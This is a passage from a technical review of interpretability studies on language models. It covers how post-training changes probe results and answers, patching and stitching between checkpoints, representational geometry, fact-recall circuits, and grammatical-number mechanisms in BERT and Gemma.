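| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.36 |
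| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 | −0.06 |

The average change is −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. In models with intermediate checkpoints, most of the decline occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The average is similar over three wordings of the prompt, at −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three. The six models also aren't six independent tests, since two are versions of Gemma 3 and two are OLMo models.

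The negative values may arise because the models rely on the same signs of AI writing in news and in chats, although some of those signs indicate human writing in chats. A model that did this would score below zero on one of the two. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models represent authorship correctly but use it in reverse. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe trained on the newspaper segments also sorted the chat messages the wrong way round, with a median $d'$ of about −0.5. Several post-trained models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, and the students' messages in this set contained more of both.

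### Probes at the text and at the answer

Laubrock then tested probes trained on each base model on its final version, and vice versa. At positions within the text, the average loss in $d'$ was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position, it was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

The result for the text positions is weaker than it looks, because 89% of the probe measurements on the textbook summaries and 67% of those on the newspaper segments were already at the maximum score, where a small loss can't show up. The chat messages are a fairer test, and there the largest loss for any model was 0.16. In Gemma 3, a comparison of whole states with CKA found noticeable changes at the text positions too. The direction that separates the classes evidently remained while other parts of the states changed.

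New probes at the last position also did worse after post-training in most of the six models, on at least one set of texts. In Gemma 3 4B, $d'$ fell by 0.52 on the newspaper segments and 0.90 on the summaries. It also fell in Gemma 3 12B, OLMo 3 Think and Qwen3, while OLMo 2 showed no decline and Apertus got worse on one set and better on another. Because these probes were trained afresh, a change of direction can't explain the losses. It is therefore too simple to say that post-training changes only the readout and leaves the representation intact, even for the judgement that best fits that description.

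### Swapping layers between checkpoints

A failing probe doesn't show which part of the model changed the answers. Model stitching tests this by combining the first few layers of one checkpoint with the remaining layers of another. The residual stream passes between them unchanged, as in probe transfer.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs one model, the donor, on a prompt and stores its states at one layer. The researcher then runs a second model, the recipient, on the same prompt and replaces its states at that layer with the donor's, but only at chosen positions, such as the tokens of the text. If the recipient's answers become like the donor's, the replaced states carried the difference between the two models' answers at that layer.

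Laubrock used both methods on the textbook summaries with OLMo 2 and Apertus, comparing the base model with the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Both have 32 layers. The table gives the $d'$ of the answers:

| Model or hybrid | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base layers below, SFT layers above | 0.59 (first 8 layers) | −0.01 (first 16) |
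| SFT layers below, base layers above | −0.50 (first 8 layers) | −0.48 (first 6) |
| SFT model with base states after the text, layer 16 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Base model with SFT states after the text, layer 16 | −0.42 | −0.61 |

Each hybrid's answers resembled those of the model that supplied its lower layers, which would not be expected if fine-tuning had changed only the final stage of processing. But some hybrids scored well outside the range of the two original models. Apertus with only its first layer from the SFT model scored 0.73, better than either original. Hybrids stayed close to that range when judging whether simple factual statements are true, a judgement that fine-tuning had hardly changed. However, those answers were far from chance, so a small disturbance was less likely to reorder them. The early layers clearly matter here, but the stitching results show only roughly how much.

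At layer 16, patching the states of the question and the answer cue, which follow the text, transferred all or most of the difference in both directions. Patching the states of the text itself changed almost nothing. In lower layers, the text states carried between 22% and 64% of the difference in Apertus, depending on the layer and the direction, but none of it in OLMo 2.

Laubrock points out a limit of the null result for the text states at layer 16. By then, later positions have already attended to the recipient's own text states in 15 lower layers, so replacing the text states may come too late. The experiment shows where the difference between the checkpoints is at layer 16, but it doesn't show whether that difference came from a change in the text states at an earlier layer.

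### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Authorship answers got worse, so Laubrock repeated the analysis on a judgement that improved. The models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. In every base model, a probe trained on such statements at the last position reached the maximum $d'$ of 4.54. The answers were another matter:

| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
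|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Four models improved a lot, but the starting values for the two Gemma base models are unreliable because these models put less than a third of their probability on "True" and "False" combined. Laubrock takes the perfect probe scores to mean that the base models already combined the fact with the negation but failed to use the result.

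That doesn't quite follow, because every statement in this set is negated. A statement is therefore true exactly when the city and the country don't belong together, and a probe can score perfectly by labelling mismatches "true", even if the model doesn't represent how "not" changes a sentence's meaning. Another of Laubrock's tests suggests that this happened in the base models. A probe trained on statements without negation tended to label true negated statements false and false ones true, with a $d'$ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way tended to label them correctly, with a $d'$ of 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 3.05 in Apertus. So fine-tuning probably changed what these models represent at the last position, as well as how they use it.

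Patching supports this for OLMo 2. The effect of a patch can be written as the share of the difference between two checkpoints that it transfers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{d'_{\text{patched}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}{d'_{\text{donor}} - d'_{\text{recipient}}}$$

On a subset of 100 pairs, the base model scored 0.34 and the SFT model 3.09. Replacing the base model's layer 12 states at the statement's tokens with the SFT model's raised its score to 2.59, recovering 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The share was still 75% when the question came after the statement, so OLMo 2 must encode the negated statement itself differently after fine-tuning. In the other three models, the statement's tokens accounted for at most 19% to 45% of the improvement, depending on the model. From about the middle of the network onward, the states after the statement carried nearly all of the improvement in all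 four models.

### What decides whether answers get better or worse?

One possible explanation is the fine-tuning data. Laubrock ran a keyword search on the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The search may have missed examples, and the match could be a coincidence, so Laubrock also ran a training experiment.

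Each run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs added about 2,000 authorship judgements of German news articles, with either correct or random labels. These are the resulting $d'$ values on the three original sets:

| Added judgements | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
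| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but made its answers on chat messages worse than chance. A new probe could still decode authorship from the chats almost as well as in the base model (1.32 against 1.42). The answers apparently followed whatever features distinguish AI writing in news. Across the 300 chats, their rank correlation with the scores of a news probe trained on the original base model was 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels.

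At the text positions, probes lost at most 0.02 when moved between the base and fine-tuned models, except in one case where they lost 0.15. At the last position, the loss on newspaper segments was 2.09 after fine-tuning on correct labels and 0.86 after fine-tuning on random ones. Fine-tuning on random labels therefore changed the representations at the last position considerably but hardly affected the model's answers, so a large change there isn't a sign that the model has learned anything useful.

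This is the best evidence that a small amount of training can change a model's answers without much effect on how it represents the text. It doesn't explain why the official fine-tuning made OLMo 2's answers worse, since the run without added judgements didn't reproduce that decline. That run used only 2% of the original conversations and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

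### Who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave"?

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested a grammatical relation, which is closer to what researchers probed in BERT than authorship or truth is. In "John told Mary to leave" (object control), the person who is to leave is Mary. In "John promised Mary to leave" (subject control), it is John. Choosing the nearest noun before "leave" gives the right answer for "told" and the wrong one for "promised".

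The test has 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type, and measures the choice between the two people in three ways:

1. *Behaviour.* The model answers a question or chooses between two paraphrases, and the score is the average of the two formats.
2. *Output readout.* The model's own output weights are applied to the states at each layer, and the best layer counts.
3. *Probe.* A linear probe reads the states of the two names, the verb "leave", or some combination of them, and the best layer and combination count.

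| Model | Version | Behaviour | Output readout | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | base | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 |
| | instruct | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | base | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| | instruct | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |

All three scores fell in both models. In Llama, the probe's best score fell from 39 correct sentences to 30, so post-training can reduce what a probe finds. The larger Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar drop in probe score, from 0.958 to 0.750, while its behavioural score stayed at 0.708. In Qwen3 1.7B, the probe's score barely changed (0.986 to 0.958), and the behavioural score improved from 0.708 to 0.771.

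With 48 sentences, these differences are hard to interpret. The 95% intervals for individual results are 0.23 to 0.42 wide. Both small assistants got 49 of 96 answers right, one more than expected from guessing, and their base models weren't far above chance. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning hurt Qwen3 0.6B's behaviour more than its encoding, because behaviour fell by 14% of its original value and the probe's score by 11%. In percentage points, however, the probe's score fell more, by 10 points compared with 8 for behaviour.

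A more basic problem is that the probe may have learned to identify the verb rather than who is to leave. "Promised" always goes with one pattern and "told" with the other, and all eight German subject-control sentences use the same verb. Lu and colleagues checked this by removing every sentence with a given verb from the training data and testing the probe on those sentences. Accuracy on subject control dropped by at least 30 points in all six of the smaller models in their main comparison, including the four in the table. Llama's lower score after tuning could therefore mean that its states distinguish these verbs less clearly, which is a smaller loss than no longer representing who is to leave. Only Qwen3 14B Instruct passed the check, with its score falling from 0.958 to 0.944, and the study has no base version to compare it with.

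The 14B model chose the right paraphrase for only 58% of subject-control sentences, although a probe got all of them right. In a forced choice averaged over both orders of the options, the model got 94% right. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from the task format.

Lu and colleagues also patched states between sentences to find the layer with the most influence on the answer. In the Qwen3 0.6B base model this was layer 18 to 20, about where the probe did best. In the instruct version it was layer 26, ten layers above the probe's best layer. This comparison rests on one small model, but Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, found a compatible result in six pairs of models. Zhou decoded a next-word prediction from every layer and measured its distance from the final one. In the instruction-tuned models, these predictions stayed further from the final one until later in the network.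 Tuned models may settle on an answer later, which would shift the layers where the answer forms upward even if grammar remained decodable at the same layers.

### Larger tests of grammar and meaning

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B on data that included 67,000 English sentence pairs, such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". On syntax, probes at the last layer scored 97%, but the models scored only 56.1% when asked which sentence was better.

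The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which trains on labelled examples while the model gets a single prompt with none. Comparing base and chat versions is more informative. Their probe scores barely differed at any layer, for grammar or for meaning. When prompted, the chat models judged grammar better than the base models did, but not meaning. The probes used by He and colleagues also read a text position, the last token of each sentence, with no question after it. Their results agree with Laubrock's on what post-training leaves unchanged, but show that it improved answers on grammar, whereas Lu and colleagues mostly saw a decline.

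*Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compared probe accuracy at the text's tokens and at the output tokens in Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5. The models did five yes-or-no tasks, including grammaticality, stereotypes and world knowledge. Each text came with an instruction before it, an instruction after it, or four worked examples and no instruction. Probe accuracy at the text's tokens varied by at most 0.7 points either way between these versions, compared with 2.2 points at the output tokens. Across models and tasks, probe accuracy at the output tokens rose and fell with the accuracy of the models' answers (Kendall's τ = 0.62), while probe accuracy at the text's tokens did not (τ = −0.15).

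Some of the stronger correlation may arise because the output states include the "yes" or "no" that the model has just written, which would let a probe read the answer directly from that word. Consistent with this, the agreement between probe and answer was highest in the earliest layers. An intervention gives better evidence. Answers got worse when the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the instruction, but hardly changed when they stopped only the text's tokens from doing so.

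Waldis and colleagues also found more task information at the output positions of instruction-tuned models than in their base models, and little change at the text positions. Laubrock likewise found little change at the text positions, but found less information at the last position in four of six models. The tasks may explain this difference, since questions about grammar and plausibility resemble what assistants learn to answer, while questions about AI authorship apparently don't appear in their training.

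### What this means for results read at the words

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, independently tested which positions carry a fine-tuned behaviour. When a decoder generates an answer, it uses stored vectors for every earlier token, called the KV cache. They fine-tuned three models on 12 narrow tasks and swapped these vectors between the original and fine-tuned versions. The original models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment tests further fine-tuning.

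Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred through the vectors stored for the prompt. When the original model wrote from the fine-tuned model's stored vectors, it began answering in German. The effect came mainly from the system prompt, the chat template and the last token of the prompt, while the user's own text added little. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not transfer, and depended on the weights used to write the answer. Patching the prompt can therefore miss part of what fine-tuning does, especially when answers are longer than the single word in Laubrock's study. Loos and Eberle also found that behaviour depended less on the stored vectors when they used higher learning rates or updated all the weights.

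Most of the BERT and GPT-2 results, including those on parts of speech, dependency trees and coreference, come from states at the words themselves. These results should carry over to assistants best. The evidence for this is indirect, since it doesn't come from transferred grammar probes, and OLMo 2's handling of negation shows that fine-tuning can also change the states at a text's words. Results from the last token of a prompt are less likely to carry over. If an assistant's layer profile at that token differs from its base model's, the cause may be a change in how it forms answers, even if the grammar of the text is still decodable in the same layers.

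## Do models with the same probe results work the same way inside?

Models with the same probe results don't necessarily work the same way inside. Two versions of one model, such as a base model and its assistant, can represent a text similarly and still answer differently. Separately trained models can differ in more ways. Some have nearly the same probe scores but representations with very different geometry, and some seem to recall facts with different parts of the network. A model whose states yield better syntax trees isn't reliably better at grammar. But interventions show that models use some of the information probes find, and the best evidence concerns grammatical number.

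Probe scores alone can't show whether two models work the same way inside. Suppose two models both store whether a noun is singular or plural twice, in coordinates 1 and 2, but later layers read coordinate 1 in the first model and coordinate 2 in the second. A probe would do equally well on both. Setting coordinate 1 to zero would disrupt verb agreement in the first model but not in the second.

### How many dimensions the states fill

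A model with 4,096 coordinates per state may vary much more along some directions than along others. Principal component analysis measures this. It finds the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. If the variances along these directions are $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, the effective dimensionality at 90% is

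$$k_{90} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d} \ge 0.9\right\}$$

Li and Subramani computed this for the models they had probed. The last column gives the number of components that account for half the variance in the middle layer.

| Model | Coordinates | 90%, first layer | 90%, middle layer | 90%, last layer | 50%, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
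| BERT-base | 768 | 461 | 451 | 446 | 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 | 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 | 8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 | 310 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 | 240 |

In GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance halfway through the network. Li and Subramani describe the other models as compressing gradually. That description fits BERT and Gemma 2, but Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 need more components in the middle than at the start. Gemma 2 is an intermediate case, because eight directions account for half of its variance.

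The models split by family rather than by age. GPT-2 from 2019 behaves like Qwen2.5 from 2024, and BERT is closer to Llama 3.1 than to GPT-2. Post-training makes little difference. The assistant version of Qwen2.5 1.5B still needs one component in the middle layer, and the assistant version of Llama 3.1 needs 1,957. Yet in every base model in the table, a linear probe halfway up the network identifies 96% to 98% of English inflections.

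### A few very large values

A probe can tell eight grammatical forms apart in states that vary almost entirely along one direction because variance depends on squares, so a few extreme values can account for most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one word in a hundred has the value 8,000 in one coordinate and all other words have 0 there. That coordinate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 8,000² = 633,600. If the other 1,535 coordinates have a variance of 10 each, they add up to only 15,350. The first coordinate then accounts for 98% of the total variance, although the other 99 words in a hundred still differ from one another in all the remaining coordinates.

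Li and Subramani's measurements are consistent with this, because the collapse coincides with very large coordinates, such as the values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. A dimensionality of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the states hold only as much information as a single number. The large values may still make a probe harder to train, which could explain why the neural-network probe did so poorly on inflection at the last layer of the smallest GPT-2. The linear probe still identifies 91% of inflections correctly at that layer, even though it remains collapsed, with three components explaining 90% of the variance.

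*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) explains where such values come from in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the first token's state can become extremely large. When this happens, the set of states becomes compressed, and the first token starts to attract much of the other tokens' attention. The paper proves that activations of this size must produce compression, and its ablation experiments support the proof. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that the large activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then hardly change direction, which makes the states that later layers receive less diverse.

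The split between families may therefore partly reflect which tokens entered the analysis. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally receive text without a start marker, so a sentence's first word occupies the position where the large activations form. BERT, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 normally have a marker in that position, which isn't one of the words Li and Subramani labelled. This explanation is only a conjecture, and OLMo 2 doesn't fit it well, since it normally has no start marker but doesn't collapse. Repeating the analysis without the first word of each sentence would test it.

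In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* reported a related property, called anisotropy, in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Their states occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have states pointing in similar directions. For some years researchers widely took this to be typical of transformers. In 2024, Machina and Mercer's *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* presented the larger Pythia models as counterexamples, with states spread much more evenly around the origin. That finding concerns states at Pythia's output, so it is compatible with the collapse in Pythia's middle layers.

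A model's states can lie in a narrow cone without having a low effective dimensionality. The states (100, 1) and (100, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Principal component analysis first subtracts their average, (100, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so all the remaining variation is in the second coordinate. States with thousands of coordinates could share a large average in the same way and still vary in every dimension around it. Researchers therefore need to report both the narrowness of the cone and the effective dimensionality.

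### Does the collapse make a model harder to steer?

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its states. The added vector might have less effect if nearly all the variance lies along one direction. Li and Subramani write in their abstract that steering works less well in the compressed layers of strongly compressed models, but their detailed results don't support this.

For each inflection $i$, they computed the vector

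$$s_i = \mu_i - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\mu_j$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average state for that inflection, $C$ is the set of inflections, and $\lambda$ took values from 1 to 100. With $\lambda = 1$, the vector runs from the average of the other inflections to the average of the desired one. They added it to the states of 1,000 test words, so that "jumped", for instance, should come to look like an "-ing" form. In most models this changed the label in 98% to 100% of cases at every layer, including the collapsed ones. The exception was DeBERTa v3 large, where steering suddenly became less effective about three quarters of the way up. DeBERTa is one of the models that compress gradually, so it is a counterexample to the proposed link.

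The high success rates also show less than they seem to, because the judge was Li and Subramani's own linear probe. If the probe scores an inflection $c$ with weights $w_c$, adding $s$ to a state $h$ gives

$$(h + s)\cdot w_c = h \cdot w_c + s \cdot w_c$$

The second term is the same for every word, so a vector that raises the score for "-ing" sufficiently more than the other scores will make the classifier label every word "-ing". The test doesn't use the model's later layers. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured changes in the classifier, not in the model's output. A fair test of the link would add the vector at a collapsed layer, let the model continue, and check which word forms it predicts.

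### Where models recall facts

Besides the geometry of their states, two models could also differ in which components recall a fact. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 decoders from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, including versions that DeepSeek had distilled. For each model, it used 100 facts that the model completed correctly. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, the subject is "The Eiffel Tower" and the answer is "Paris". Earlier work on GPT-style models had located this recall in the early feed-forward steps at the subject's last token.

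Their first test adds noise to the subject's vectors, which makes the correct answer less likely, then restores the clean output of one attention or feed-forward step. The effect of that step is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, one output restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

If noise lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.1 and restoring the original output raises it to 0.4, the effect is 0.3. At the subject's last token, the largest effects in most GPT and Llama models came from early feed-forward steps. The Qwen models also had large effects in early attention steps.

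Their second test points the other way. It restores a whole state but keeps the noisy version of either the attention or the feed-forward outputs in the layers where the effect was most concentrated. If the benefit of restoring the state disappears, it had to pass through those outputs. The table shows how much of the benefit was lost:

| Model | Attention kept noisy | Feed-forward kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
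| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen2.5 depends on its feed-forward steps about as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because information can travel around a blocked attention layer. They may be right, but the test showed a sizeable attention effect in GPT-2 XL, which is supposed to rely on feed-forward steps.

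They therefore used a stronger intervention, called a knockout, which sets the attention or feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then took the 50 tokens to which the model gave the highest probability and counted how many were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking early feed-forward steps greatly reduced this count in GPT-2 XL and two of the three Llama models. In most Qwen models, blocking early attention also greatly reduced it. However, Llama 3.2 3B also depended on early attention, and a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave inconsistent results.

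One objection is that the model may need early attention to read the subject's name, however it processes the fact afterwards. Busigin and Pinter showed that attention in the first few layers joins the pieces of a split word, so blocking it could disrupt how the model reads the name. Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration test with single-token subjects, and early attention still had a strong effect in Qwen2.5 1.5B. This answers the objection for the restoration test but not for the knockout.

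They also looked for a cause in the models' design, but the width of the feed-forward step, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary size did not separate the two patterns. Distilled models mostly resembled the base models they came from, so the difference probably arises before post-training. The safest conclusion is that early attention matters more for recall in Qwen2.5 than in most GPT and Llama models, not that it replaces the feed-forward steps.

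Six of these models are also in Li and Subramani's study. GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 1.5B have similar geometry, in that both collapse in the middle layers, but GPT-2 XL's pattern of recall is closer to that of Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't collapse. Choe and colleagues didn't run any probes, though, and recalling a capital city is a different task from representing a past tense. The comparison therefore shows that models with similar inflection scores can differ elsewhere, but not that they handle inflection differently.

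### Better trees without better grammar

If syntax trees in a model's states guided its predictions, we might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this on 32 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, including encoders, decoders and models that combine the two.

Graichen and colleagues measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in which only one sentence per pair is acceptable. For example, "Many girls insulted themselves" is paired with "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They measured syntax as the share of correct links in the trees that a probe recovered from the acceptable sentences. They used three probes: Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a version of it that can only rotate and rescale the states, and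 one that identifies the word each word depends on. Before probing, they subtracted the layer-0 vectors from the states to reduce the influence of word meaning. They used each model's best layer.

They then fitted a straight line across the models,

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{tree accuracy} + \text{error}$$

with these results:

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
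|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Word it depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with tree accuracy 10 points higher scores 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes differs significantly from zero, but a modest relation could still exist. With 32 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the correlation for the first row is about 0.28. The sample is also less varied than 32 models would suggest, because it includes four versions of GPT-2, four of Pythia and five of Llama.

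In Graichen and colleagues' review, larger models and models trained on more text generally scored higher on BLiMP, and models that did well on one kind of grammar tended to do well on the others. The scores are therefore not simply too noisy to predict, but tree accuracy captures little of what makes a model do well across the benchmark.

A correlation could also mislead because a model with better states in general might do well on both measures without ever using the trees. The researchers therefore added a control probe unrelated to syntax. It takes pairs of words with the same part of speech and predicts how far apart they are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. If scores on the control probe predict performance on grammar as well as scores on the tree probe do, the correlation is not evidence that the trees in particular matter.

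Only one of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, anaphor agreement, showed a significant relation with tree accuracy. This area includes the choice between "themselves" and "herself", and the relation appeared with two of the three probes. The researchers suspect that it is spurious, partly because the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms for no obvious reason. Their caution is sensible given how many relations they tested. But the relation stayed significant when the regression also included the control, so the general quality of the states doesn't explain it.

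A finer test looked at individual links, such as the one between the subject and its verb in an agreement sentence. For three of four difficult sets of sentences, the probe's success on the relevant link matched the model's success on the pair in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. Two unrelated outcomes would match about as often. For example, if the probe and the model are each right 60% of the time, independently, both are right in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 16%, so they match in 52%. The accuracy of whole trees was little better at predicting the model's success. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly more accurate for the pairs they got right.

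These results are a good reason not to substitute a probe for a grammar test. They don't show that models ignore syntactic information, because the experiments didn't change the models' internal states. A model might use a few links that matter for a given choice, while a tree score averages over all of them. It might also use the information in a form that these probes don't detect.

### Erasing number from BERT

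Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, tested directly whether BERT-base uses information about grammatical number. They hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether the model preferred "goes" to "go". Choosing correctly requires matching the verb to the singular "boy" rather than the nearby plural "keys".

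They then erased number from the states at one layer. They trained a linear probe for number and removed the part of each state that lies along the probe's direction, as Acevedo and colleagues did with their syntax averages. A second probe may still find number along another direction, so they trained one on the altered states, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could find number. They then ran BERT's remaining layers on the altered states, which Acevedo and colleagues did not do.

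BERT's accuracy dropped in line with the loss of information in later layers. Erasing number at the noun lowered accuracy only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the hidden verb lowered accuracy only after layer 9. So BERT passes number from the noun to the verb's position before that point. Ordinary probing results are consistent with this, since number becomes decodable at the hidden verb over the first seven layers, but they couldn't have shown when BERT stops relying on number at the noun.

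The most important result for probing is that a probe can read a property almost perfectly along directions that the model doesn't rely on at a given position. BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun's directions at the verb's position did almost no harm, and neither did erasing the verb's directions at the noun, which also shows that deleting directions doesn't in itself damage BERT. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together could decode number almost perfectly from both, yet erasing its directions had little effect at the hidden verb.

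Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention to trace how information from the noun reaches the verb. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they prevented the verb's position from attending to the noun, but by up to 40 points when they prevented every token from doing so. Most of the information evidently reaches the verb through other words in the sentence.

### One signal for two languages

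The same property has been easier to trace in Gemma 2B, a newer decoder. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied how the model chooses between verb forms such as "has" and "have". They patched the output of one component at a time between a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one. One attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect on the choice. In a principal component analysis, its outputs for singular and plural subjects separated along a single direction. One neuron in the same layer's feed-forward step responds to this signal, and it promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when its value is negative.

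The same head had a similar effect in Spanish sentences. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had found in English and added it to the head's output while Gemma read Spanish. Gemma switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Its other likely predictions hardly changed. Unlike Li and Subramani's steering test, this one measures the model's predicted words, so it shows that Gemma uses the direction.

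In both BERT and Gemma 2B, information about the subject's number moves to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the words in between also come to carry it. The transfer is over by layer 8 of 12 in BERT, whereas Gemma 2B's main head is in the fourteenth of 18 layers (layer 13, counting from 0). The two studies used different sentences and interventions, so this difference in depth is only suggestive. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a head with the same role at about the same relative depth in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely reversed the Spanish predictions only for plural subjects. All three Gemma models come from Google, and the study covers only two languages.

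Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended this kind of test to 29 languages and six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They asked each model to conjugate a verb, using prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense" followed by a pronoun. They patched one attention head at a time between prompts with different pronouns and measured how much the model's preference between the two verb endings shifted. Repeating this for every head identified the heads that matter for each language.

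Within each model, they correlated the maps of different languages. The maps were similar for languages whose verbs change with the subject, even when the languages weren't closely related. They were less similar for languages such as Chinese, whose verbs don't change. English fell in between, and came closer to the first group in the third person singular, where its verbs take an "-s". Heads that mattered in two languages also tended to attend to the same parts of the prompt, so they probably do the same job in both.

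The prompt is artificial because it names the task and supplies the infinitive. The researchers also kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly. A model might use other heads in ordinary sentences or when it makes mistakes. Gidi and colleagues never compared heads between models, because a head's position in one network doesn't correspond to a fixed position in another. Their results show that languages share components within each of several models, but Llama and Qwen might still conjugate a verb in different ways.

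## What would agreement across many models establish?

Agreement across many models would establish that a probe can read the property from models of that kind, but not that the models encode it in the same way. Many of the models are also closely related, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence. Experiments that translate one model's states into another's give better evidence of a shared internal organisation, but so far they mostly concern properties such as truth and sentiment, not grammar.

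The clearest agreement in the newer work is that Li and Subramani could read inflection at almost every layer of all 19 models they tested in English. To conclude from this that the models share an internal organisation, one would also have to accept four claims:

1. The curves match because of what the models learned from text, and not because of the words, the probe or the network design.
2. The models are independent enough for 19 matching curves to be much stronger evidence than a few.
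3. Models with matching curves encode inflection in the same way.
4. The models also use the encoded information in the same way.

No probe score can support claim 4, and models with similar inflection scores seem to use different components to recall facts. Claim 3 is the easiest to settle because a short proof shows that it doesn't follow.

### Equal scores from different codes

Suppose that a second model's states are $h' = Ah$, where $h$ is the first model's state for the same word and $A$ is a matrix with an inverse. Each coordinate in the second model can then mix all the coordinates in the first, so that no coordinate matches. Take any linear probe on the first model, with weights $w$ and offset $b$. For the second model, use the weights $w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$ and the same offset:

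$$w' \cdot h' + b = w^\top A^{-1} A h + b = w \cdot h + b$$

The two probes compute the same sum for every word, so they give it the same label. Because $A$ is invertible, every probe on the second model also has a counterpart on the first. The best unregularised linear probe is therefore equally accurate on both. This holds at each layer, so two models could have identical layer profiles even if a different matrix relates them at every layer.

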